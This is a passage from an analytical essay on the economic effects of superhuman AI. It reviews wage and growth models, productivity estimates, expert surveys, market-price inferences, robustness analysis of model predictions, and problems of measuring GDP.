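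Workers also care about the path to the final wage. Restrepo expects pay for each kind of worker to change gradually if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, and in jumps if computing power is plentiful and each new algorithm is used immediately. In the second case, workers doing the last tasks that machines can't do may earn very high wages for a time, then lose the premium as soon as an algorithm can do their work.

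A limit on computing power would change the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a world where total computing power can never exceed some maximum. If replacing everyone in an essential physical job would take more than that maximum, some people keep the job forever. For example, if it took a thousand chips to replace each of a million builders, and the world could never run more than half a billion chips, machines could replace at most half the builders. Those who remained would still be scarce, and their pay would have no fixed ceiling.

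### Jobs that people keep for people

People might keep doing some work even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, a society that reserves enough of these tasks for humans has the same wages as one whose machines can't do them. Wages grow fastest when 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. In the 20-year scenario, a government trying to maximise wage growth would let automation run freely until year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

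Korinek and Suh also explain why such jobs might not last. If AI judges turn out to be clearly fairer than human ones, it will be hard to justify keeping human judges. And if robots become indistinguishable from people, customers who want a human may not be able to tell whether they are getting one.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch protects many jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. His argument has some force for therapy, because patients mainly want to get better. It is much weaker for sport, Thompson and colleagues' counterexample, because spectators pay to see people struggle and win.

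How much these jobs could pay depends on what share of a richer society's spending goes to them. Suppose output grows 50-fold and people spend 5% of it on work that only humans can do. Those workers then receive 2.5 times the original output. Workers used to receive two thirds of the original output, so average pay is nearly four times as high even though the labour share has fallen to 5%. If people spend only 1%, average pay falls by a quarter.

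Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses and sailboats has never disappeared, although cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes. But if total spending on human work holds steady while more workers share it, they will earn less on average, and economists can't predict from theory how strongly people will prefer human work.

### Unequal wages and income from ownership

An average wage can hide large differences between workers. Korinek and Suh extend their model to workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. When the automation threshold passes a worker's limit, her pay drops to the cost of having a machine do the same work, while workers who can do harder tasks become scarcer and earn more. If there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, a shrinking minority earns ever more and almost everyone else is paid no more than a machine would cost. People with long training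 lose the most when the threshold reaches them, because their pay was highest beforehand.

Skilled workers are not necessarily safer from automation, however. According to Trammell and Korinek, AI has so far narrowed productivity differences among programmers and among customer-service staff, but widened them among entrepreneurs in developing countries. Workers can escape a falling wage if they can learn a job where pay is rising. If that job needs abilities they can't acquire, the people who have those abilities gain as landowners do.

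Total income can rise while wages fall, because some income comes from owning capital. In the table with fixed capital, output per worker rises from 2.14 at Korinek and Suh's starting point to 2.80 once labour stops being scarce. The wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50, while income from capital triples from 0.73 to 2.30. Someone who owns an average amount of capital becomes about 31% richer, while someone who owns none becomes 64% poorer. A worker would need to own about 58% of the average holding to be no worse off, and capital ownership is very uneven. Korinek and Suh's main simulations can't show who would be worse off, because they represent everyone by one household that owns all the capital and earns all the wages.

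The type of capital also matters for a while. When AI suddenly can do a whole group of tasks, there are at first too few chips to do them all. A chip then earns as much as the workers it can replace, and wages fall as firms install more chips. Once machines have taken over the whole group, additional chips make the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages rise again, while the return on chips falls to that of any other capital. Chip owners' exceptional profits during the shortage therefore don't indicate how much they will earn from chips later.

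All these wage forecasts assume that competition sets wages equal to what people's work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change that. Autor and Kausik similarly point to countries rich in minerals, where a few people often control both the income and the state. Norway is their exception, because it puts its oil profits into a public fund. Norwegians benefit from oil without working on a rig, and citizens who shared ownership of machines could likewise gain from automation that cut their wages.

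## Estimate the size and timing of the effects

The models of growth and wages show what would follow if machines took over certain kinds of work, but budget forecasters also need to know how large the effects will be and when they will come. Forecasters estimate this by adding up savings task by task, simulating the economy, surveying experts, extrapolating from past growth, or inferring investors' beliefs from market prices. The results range from 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to an economy that doubles every few weeks. Much of this range comes from assumptions about the route to superhuman AI, which forecasters often make before they calculate anything.

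### Adding up savings task by task

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by the percentage saving times that activity's share of spending. If paperwork accounts for 2% of spending and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His main calculation uses four numbers:

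- AI can help with 19.9% of the economy's tasks.
- Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task.
- Labour accounts for 57% of what the tasks cost.

Multiplying them gives 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that firms will find it harder to use AI for complex work that depends on context.

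The 19.9% is based on a study by Eloundou and colleagues, whose raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The raters had GPT-4, a 2023 model, in mind. Acemoglu's estimate therefore describes a route on which AI improves little and firms slowly adopt existing systems. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of low estimates in general in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Acemoglu's result is therefore not evidence about superhuman AI, although this doesn't make his arithmetic wrong.

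Other economists get larger estimates from similar data. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Aghion and Bunel, who expect 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who expect 0.25 to 0.6. The highest of these figures is almost 19 times Acemoglu's, mostly because of different assumptions about adoption and savings.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) makes a calculation like Acemoglu's, using new experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It keeps his 19.9% and 57%, replaces his 27% saving with a projected productivity gain of 175.1%, and estimates that overall productivity will rise by about 20% over ten years. That is 28 times Acemoglu's result, but better AI explains only a small part of the difference.

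The new calculation leaves out the 23%, so it in effect assumes that firms will profitably use AI for every task it can help with. It also uses a rise in productivity where Acemoglu uses a fall in cost. A consultant who becomes 175.1% more productive needs 36% of the time she needed before, so the labour cost of her work falls by 64%. Using that 64% saving gives a total gain of about 7%, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% reduces it to 1.7%. On these figures, more capable AI slightly more than doubles his estimate, and the rest of the increase depends on how widely firms use it.

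The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what AI had already done by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could then affect about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about 10% of the times they performed those tasks. Each use cut costs by roughly 30%, or 0.35 in the logarithmic units of their formula. With labour earning 60% of income, the gain in TFP is

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003

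or about 0.3%. This is already around two fifths of what Acemoglu allowed for a whole decade. The inputs are weak, however. The 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and the 10% is a judgement based on surveys in which 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. A gain of 0.3% spread over two years is also far too small to see in national productivity statistics.

Task accounting can produce large estimates, and Acemoglu's is small because he used small inputs. If AI affects half of all tasks, people use it 60% of the time, and each use more than halves the cost, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 14%. Hulten's rule is less accurate for changes this large, but Korinek and colleagues get 13.4% when they solve their model exactly.

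### Simulating the economy

Task accounting leaves out how people use the gains, such as by building more machines. Simulations include this, and their estimates can differ greatly as a result. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises total factor productivity by 3.1% by 2030 but GDP by 8.3%, because the economy also accumulates 13.8% more capital.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, simulates a feedback loop in its model *GATE* (2025). Investment pays for computing power, and more computing power and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, so the economy can invest more. As in the semi-endogenous growth models, ideas get harder to find. Adjustment costs also slow the loop, since building ten chip factories at once costs more than building them one after another.

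GATE has no single forecast, because users choose the settings and each combination gives a different path. But every combination follows the scaling route, in which AI's abilities depend on computing power and algorithms. If progress had to wait for a new paradigm, investment would produce less automation than GATE predicts. If a new paradigm arrived early and needed few chips, automation would come sooner than the model's dates.

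The model by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic's in-house institute published in September 2026, extends only to 2030. Users set how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it, how much each use saves, and whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The table shows the main settings and results for three scenarios. Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers.

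| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth a year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
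| **Average wage, compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| **Wage in cognitive occupations** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Wage in other occupations** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Labour share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the substantial scenario has unusual growth. During the dot-com boom, American growth peaked at 4.7%, in 1999. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital owners earn 81% more.

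Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and AI use then follows S-shaped curves that separate slowly. Weak effects in today's statistics are therefore compatible with all three scenarios.

The wage results depend on how much the supply of capital grows when returns rise, which nobody has measured for this situation. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increased by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above it. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the present return, the average wage would be 30.1% above that level. Without knowing how supply would respond, even someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 couldn't use this model to predict whether the average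 wage would rise or fall.

Cognitive workers lose mainly wages if wages adjust quickly, and mainly jobs if they adjust slowly. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of these workers are unemployed. If their wages adjusted at once, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of these workers would be unemployed.

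The model also assumes an order of automation, in which AI affects only cognitive work and robots make no rapid advances before 2030. Automated research raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% even in the extreme scenario, and those ideas do not make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't produce a growth explosion and that its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. A user who expects AI to speed up its own development has to work out the consequences outside the model and enter them as settings.

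Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI. They then put into the model the answers of the 3,259 who completed all the relevant questions. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. The median doesn't show how sharply respondents disagreed. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

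### Asking economists and forecasters

A survey can collect probabilities and draw on knowledge that no model contains. The most detailed so far is the study by Karger and colleagues, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. It ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

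Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, it runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
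- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how many firms would use it. Even the rapid scenario fell somewhat short of AGI, because people could still be better at some tasks.

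Economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14.0% on average. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
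| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Labour share, 2030 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 54.3% |
| Labour share, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Unemployment changes little because it counts only people who are looking for work. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls much more. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Under slow progress, economists expect it to fall to 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. Under rapid progress, they expect about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The 4.2 percentage point difference in 2050 is roughly 11 million people at today's population.

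Under rapid AI progress, the median forecast for annual economic growth in 2045–2049 is 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. These are all far below the 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss. But Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues review, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

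The economists also expect much weaker effects than the Anthropic model produces. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth averages about 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2029, with AI taking part in only 12% of all work. The economists expect 3.3% over the same years, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks. They must therefore believe that firms will be very slow to use it, or that other problems will cancel much of the benefit.

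The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the forecasters' written reasons. Many pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and personal computers raised productivity. Others expected shortages of chips and electricity, trade wars or an ageing population to hold growth back. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

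These reasons are persuasive for 2030 but less so for 2050. By 2050, firms would have had twenty years to adopt AI that already matched people on cost and reliability. Growth of 3.5% would be plausible if people remained essential for a few important tasks throughout, as in the weak-link models. A forecaster who relies on this assumption should explain why two more decades of AI research would not be enough to automate those tasks.

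The survey also has problems with its sample and design. About 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited completed it. Only two of the economists who did were from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues corrected for respondents' experience and region, but couldn't correct for whatever made these people willing to spend a day on the questions. They also suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past values because the survey page prominently displayed historical data.

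### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Economists who predict different growth rates may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The researcher Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was about AI's capabilities. O'Neill and colleagues similarly say that published forecasts vary because AI researchers usually expect AGI and most economists don't.

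Karger and colleagues tested this by asking for forecasts within fixed scenarios. They then divided the total variation in economists' forecasts of 2030 GDP growth into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
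| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

On this evidence, economists disagree far more about the effects of AI than about its abilities. Individual economists are also much less certain than their similar medians suggest.

The 0.3% needs careful interpretation, however, because disagreement about abilities can affect growth forecasts only if people think abilities matter for growth. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, a threefold difference. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from the low probability to the high one changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same disagreement would have changed expected growth by almost four points.

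Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Many who departed from the rapid description assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, and the growth models give very different results for that combination. The scenario also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that barely beats people at most tasks and AI that far exceeds them. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics in the table could therefore be disagreement about AI.

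The survey is good evidence that economists would still disagree if they all accepted the same description of AI in 2030. It does not refute Cunningham or O'Neill and colleagues, because the most extreme published forecasts concern AI far more capable than that description. A later panel survey in February 2026 found higher probabilities of rapid AI progress but almost the same economic forecasts, which fits the view that economists' beliefs about AI have little influence on their beliefs about growth.

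### Extrapolating from earlier eras

Robin Hanson studied growth over the whole of human history, whereas people who consider growth above 10% unprecedented are usually thinking of the last two centuries. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) and his later essays divide that history into eras with roughly constant growth rates. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

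Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. If a new era brought a similar change, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson observed that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each earlier era before the next began. Output has already grown that much in the industrial era, so he considered a new era possible within the next century, though he called the evidence weak.

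The method requires no theory of AI or assumptions about how it will be built, but it assumes that another transition will happen and will resemble the earlier ones. Farming and industry had little in common, and superhuman AI may not belong in the same series.

The main objection is that the forecast rests on only two transitions, or three if the emergence of humans counts as one. Two observations can't establish a reliable range. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 90% prediction interval based on factors of 60 and 250 runs from a 20-fold slowdown to a 300,000-fold speed-up, which includes nearly every forecast in this debate.

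The early data are also poor. Nobody recorded output 50,000 years ago, so researchers infer it from rough estimates of population and living standards. The choice to divide history into eras matters too, because a single hyperbolic curve can describe much of the same history and leads to a different forecast.

Hanson's series is still a useful reminder that long periods of steady growth have ended in large accelerations before, but it can't show how large the next one will be or when it will come.

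### Inferring beliefs from market prices

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their trades may reveal more than their survey answers. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish examined what real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) imply about AI.

If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have little reason to save. Both beliefs should raise long-term real interest rates. In the simplest model, the rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect, so if they were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be above 30%. Chow and colleagues also present evidence that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Because long-term rates were far below such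 levels, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

The inference is useful against confident predictions but is little help in judging smaller probabilities. Suppose investors see a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth for the next twenty years. In the simplest model, the yield on a 20-year inflation-protected bond would be only about half a percentage point higher than if 2% growth were certain. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would be 190 times as rich, so an extra dollar from a bond would be worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the 2% case. A 10% chance of extinction within twenty years has nearly the same effect, for the same reason.

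A difference of half a percentage point is easy to miss, because government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations can all move yields by that much. At a 50% chance of explosive growth, the difference would be about 3.6 points, which would be much harder to miss. Market prices are therefore reasonable evidence against a 50% chance, but we can't use them to tell a 10% chance from none.

The argument also depends on everyone sharing in the growth. If workers expect AI to cut their wages while the owners of machines get rich, they may save more to protect themselves, which pushes interest rates down. Whether rates rise or fall then depends on who owns the machines, which is one of the least certain features of every route. Investors may also not have thought about the question, and those who have cannot easily profit from a bet that takes twenty years to pay off.

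In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means that investors came to expect less growth, or to see extreme outcomes such as extinction or vast abundance as less likely.

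That is the opposite of what we would expect if each new model had convinced investors that an explosion was coming. But a release changes prices only to the extent that it surprises investors, and an impressive model can still disappoint those who expected more. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news moved yields during the same weeks. The result is therefore weak evidence about what investors believed in 2023 and 2024, and even weaker evidence about what AI will do.

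### Why an average over routes misleads

It may seem natural to combine all these forecasts into one number by weighting each route by its probability. The two routes from the bond example show why this doesn't work well. After twenty years, output is 1.5 times today's level with 2% growth and 190 times with 30% growth. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, mean output is

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 190 = about 20 times today's level

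The median is about 1.5 times. Neither route would produce the economy that the mean implies, and 93% of the mean comes from the route that probably won't happen. The median is a good estimate for the likelier route but doesn't reflect the other one at all.

| Chance of 30% growth | Mean output after 20 years | Median output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
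| 5% | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 20 times | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 39 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 115 times | 190 times |

Small changes in the probability of the fast route, which nobody can measure well, have large effects on mean output. Timing matters just as much. If the fast route has a 10% probability and begins with ten years of ordinary growth before growth jumps to 30% a year, mean output after twenty years falls from 20 times today's level to 3 times. Without the delay, median output stays at 1.5 times today's level until the fast route becomes more likely than the slow one, then jumps to 190 times.

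Averaging the growth rates instead gives 4.8% a year. Output would then reach 2.6 times today's level, which looks like a strong but familiar kind of boom.

The same problem affects wages. If pay rises by half on the 90% route and falls by half on the 10% route, the average forecast is a gain of 40%. A worker deciding how much to save would want to know about the 10% chance of losing half her pay.

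The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is also a median, so it would be about the same whether they considered explosive growth impossible or gave it a 10% chance. Their separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress are more useful, because a reader who gives rapid progress a 40% chance instead of 14% can reweight them.

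## Check which predictions survive a change of route

Reweighting scenarios still requires probabilities that nobody can justify. A forecaster doesn't need them for predictions that are the same on every route. Ecologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they had several mathematical models of the same animal populations and knew that each was false in some respect.

In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins recommended comparing models that simplify in different ways and relying on the results they share. Philosophers call this robustness analysis.

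### How the test works

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) explains the method with the example of a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, there are on average r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. The rate at which prey multiply when left alone is r, the predators' death rate is m, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators each catch supports. If the pesticide cuts r by 20% and raises m by 20%, the average number of predators falls by 20% and the average number of prey rises by 20%.

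This model lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. Adding a limit changes much of the model's behaviour, but the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey. The same is true if each predator can eat only so much. The result therefore comes from a structure that all the models share, in which the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.

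Weisberg describes four steps. The modeller looks for a result that the models share, then for the common structure that produces it. Next, she works out what that structure means in the real world. Finally, she varies the details to find out when the structure would stop producing the result. She can then conclude that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure is present.

Economists can treat growth models in the same way. The models with perfect substitutes, with close substitutes and with land all allow growth far above 2% a year. In each of them, machines can do all the work of making more machines. In the real world that work includes mining, chip-making and building power stations. Varying the details shows that the machines must also reproduce quickly, because in one example with close substitutes they wore out faster than they could replace themselves. The conditional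 statement is that growth will rise far above its present rate if machines can do all the work of making machines, and can do it fast enough. (This is not the only way to get fast growth, since some of the research models produce it with people still doing the production.)

As a fifth step, a forecaster of superhuman AI needs to check whether each route meets the condition. None of the four routes in the earlier table is guaranteed to meet it. Scaling, groups of agents and automated research could all produce AI that does every cognitive task while robots lag behind, and an emulated brain needs a body to do physical work such as laying bricks. So fast growth may not hold across routes, even though it is a robust result within a family of models.

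### Why agreement between models can mislead

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993, arguing that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all the models are false, or we can't tell, their agreement may reflect only what they have in common. The objection matters a great deal in economics because every economic model is false in some respect.

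Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni reply in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that a false model can contain true parts. They distinguish three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the cause the modeller is studying, such as machines that can replace workers. Galilean assumptions remove other influences, such as wars, to make the cause's effect easier to see. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable.

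Their main example is Paul Krugman's model of why industry gathers in one region, which it does when transport is cheap, large factories are more efficient than small ones and firms have some power over prices. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this assumption with ordinary transport costs and changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and industry still gathered in one region, so the result did not depend on the iceberg assumption.

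In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of this method, and that it is better at suggesting ideas than at confirming them. They point out that modellers never remove all their false assumptions, and that the models usually share too many of them to be independent. One of their examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average. The theorem holds under many changes to its assumptions but fails if bidders' valuations depend on one another, as they often do.

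In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) concede that robustness can't justify a result whose substantial assumptions are false. They argue only that we should be more confident that a result follows from its supposed cause once we know it doesn't follow from a mathematical convenience.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a newer objection in 2025, that a mathematical derivation holds whatever the world is like, so learning of one can't make a claim about the world more probable. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions in advance, so they learn something when they find that a result holds without one of those assumptions. He accepts that what they learn isn't empirical evidence.

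The defenders seem right about what robustness analysis can do, but the critics are right that it can do little when nobody has tested the main assumption. In the AI literature, Aghion and colleagues, Korinek and Suh, and Jones and Tonetti all combine tasks with the same formula, so agreement among the three is only slightly better evidence than one of them alone.

We can still learn from a result that fails the test. For example, adding land to a wage model can turn a rise in wages into a fall. Since land exists and machines need it, the reversal reflects a real influence on wages.

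### Verdicts on the main predictions

The table covers scaling, many agents and services, automated AI research, and whole brain emulation. It assumes that each route leads to AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks. A technique nobody has thought of could change any of the verdicts.

| Prediction | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work that machines can do falls to what employers would pay for the machine | Holds on all four routes | Employers can choose the cheaper option |
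| Output rises at least once, as firms adopt AI | Holds on all four routes | Firms adopt AI where it lowers their costs |
| Growth stays far above 2% a year | Holds under a condition | Machines also do the physical work of making machines, and do it quickly, or automated research outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas |
| The labour share falls towards zero | Holds under a condition | People don't keep spending a large part of their income on work that only humans can do |
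| Real interest rates rise | Holds under a condition | Machines reproduce quickly |
| The average wage rises, or falls | Open | Depends on the supply of capital, on land and on whether new technology helps workers |
| Superhuman AI arrives by a given date | Open | Each route has its own obstacles |
| A few owners receive most of the income | Open | Depends on law, competition and politics |

The ceiling on pay holds on every route because it depends on so few assumptions, but it applies only to work that machines can do. Pay for other work, such as building and nursing, might rise at the same time, so we can't use the ceiling to predict the average wage.

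The one-off rise in output is equally modest, possibly less than a fifth if AI takes over only cognitive work. In one model, faster invention slows growth later on.

Whether the labour share falls depends mostly on what people want to buy. Even if we knew which technique will produce superhuman AI, we would not know how much people will pay for human carers or football players.

For interest rates, the condition follows from the formula for machines that build machines, whose number grows by sA − d a year. The saving rate s is at most one, because people can't save more than their whole output. The return on a machine after wear, A − d, is therefore at least the growth rate. If the economy grew by 20% a year in this way, investors would earn at least 20%, and they would earn 120% if people saved 20% of output and 5% of machines wore out each year. Interest rates would have to be similarly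 high, or everyone would borrow to buy machines. In the years before such machines exist, interest rates could rise or fall, because worried workers may save more.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that rapid AI progress could greatly increase wealth inequality. This is plausible on all four routes if the people who own most capital today continue to own most of it. But the prediction depends on that condition, because the same income would be distributed very differently under a market with many AI suppliers, a single successful laboratory, or a public fund that owns shares for every citizen.

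### Assumptions behind every verdict

These verdicts share several assumptions that changing the route does not test. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar writes that most economists treat their projections as simulations in which all else stays equal. He would hesitate to bet much money on such predictions because some of those other conditions are certain to change.

One assumption is that companies compete to sell the AI and the law lets it do the work. Suppose it costs $10 to run an AI accountant for an hour and a human accountant earns $40. If many companies sell the AI, competition pushes its price down to about $10, and human pay falls with it. A single supplier could charge $39. Accountants' pay would then barely fall, customers would save almost nothing, and the supplier would make $29 an hour on every copy. A licensing law that reserved the work for people would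 also protect their pay.

Another such prediction is that human property will stay secure. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations ("ems"), suggests that ordinary humans might live comfortably on their investments, much as retirees do now. Ems would have reason to respect human property because they would depend on the same laws. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a review on Econlib that fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a human year would be about 40%.

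That is correct for about a hundred generations a year, although the 0.5% is invented. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the year or two that the emulation era might last. A prediction that capital owners will become rich therefore needs a reason to expect them to keep their capital.

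The models also assume that there is no catastrophe. This is what Kuorikoski and colleagues call a Galilean assumption, and it is reasonable for studying how automation affects wages. But the results are not evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, because the models exclude that possibility from the start.

### What GDP measures when prices collapse

The growth predictions also depend on GDP remaining a useful measure. GDP weights goods by their prices, which works well when relative prices change slowly, but superhuman AI could make some services thousands of times cheaper while others cost as much as before.

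Topher Hallquist, a reader of Caplan's review, illustrated the problem by imagining the year 2116. The average income today buys about 5.5 times the cheapest adequate diet, and in his scenario it buys 40 to 50 times that diet. Measured in food, this is roughly eightfold growth, or a little over 2% a year. But personal assistants, which only the rich can afford today, have become almost free, and a robot butler costs about as much as a washing machine. Hallquist asked whether such an economy had grown eightfold or by much more.

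Answering him requires choosing a set of prices. Suppose people now buy 90 units of ordinary goods at $1 each and one hour of personal assistance at $10, for a total of $100. Later they buy 180 units of ordinary goods, still at $1 each, and 1,000 hours of assistance at one cent an hour.

| Method | Growth in output |
|---|---|
| Old prices | 102-fold |
| New prices | 2.1-fold |
| Prices updated continually along the way | About 3.2-fold |

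The 1,000 hours of assistance are worth $10,000 at the old prices, which is most of the total, but only $10 at the new prices, which is almost none of it. Statistical offices in rich countries mostly update the prices every year, which gives a result close to the last row if the change is gradual. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and the range from 2.1 to 102 is wider than most disagreements between economists about AI.

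Computers already show the effect on a smaller scale. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that they perform a huge number of tasks but take up a tiny part of household budgets, because they do each task cheaply. An AI that gave everyone an excellent doctor for free could improve life enormously while reducing measured spending, because it would replace paid consultations.

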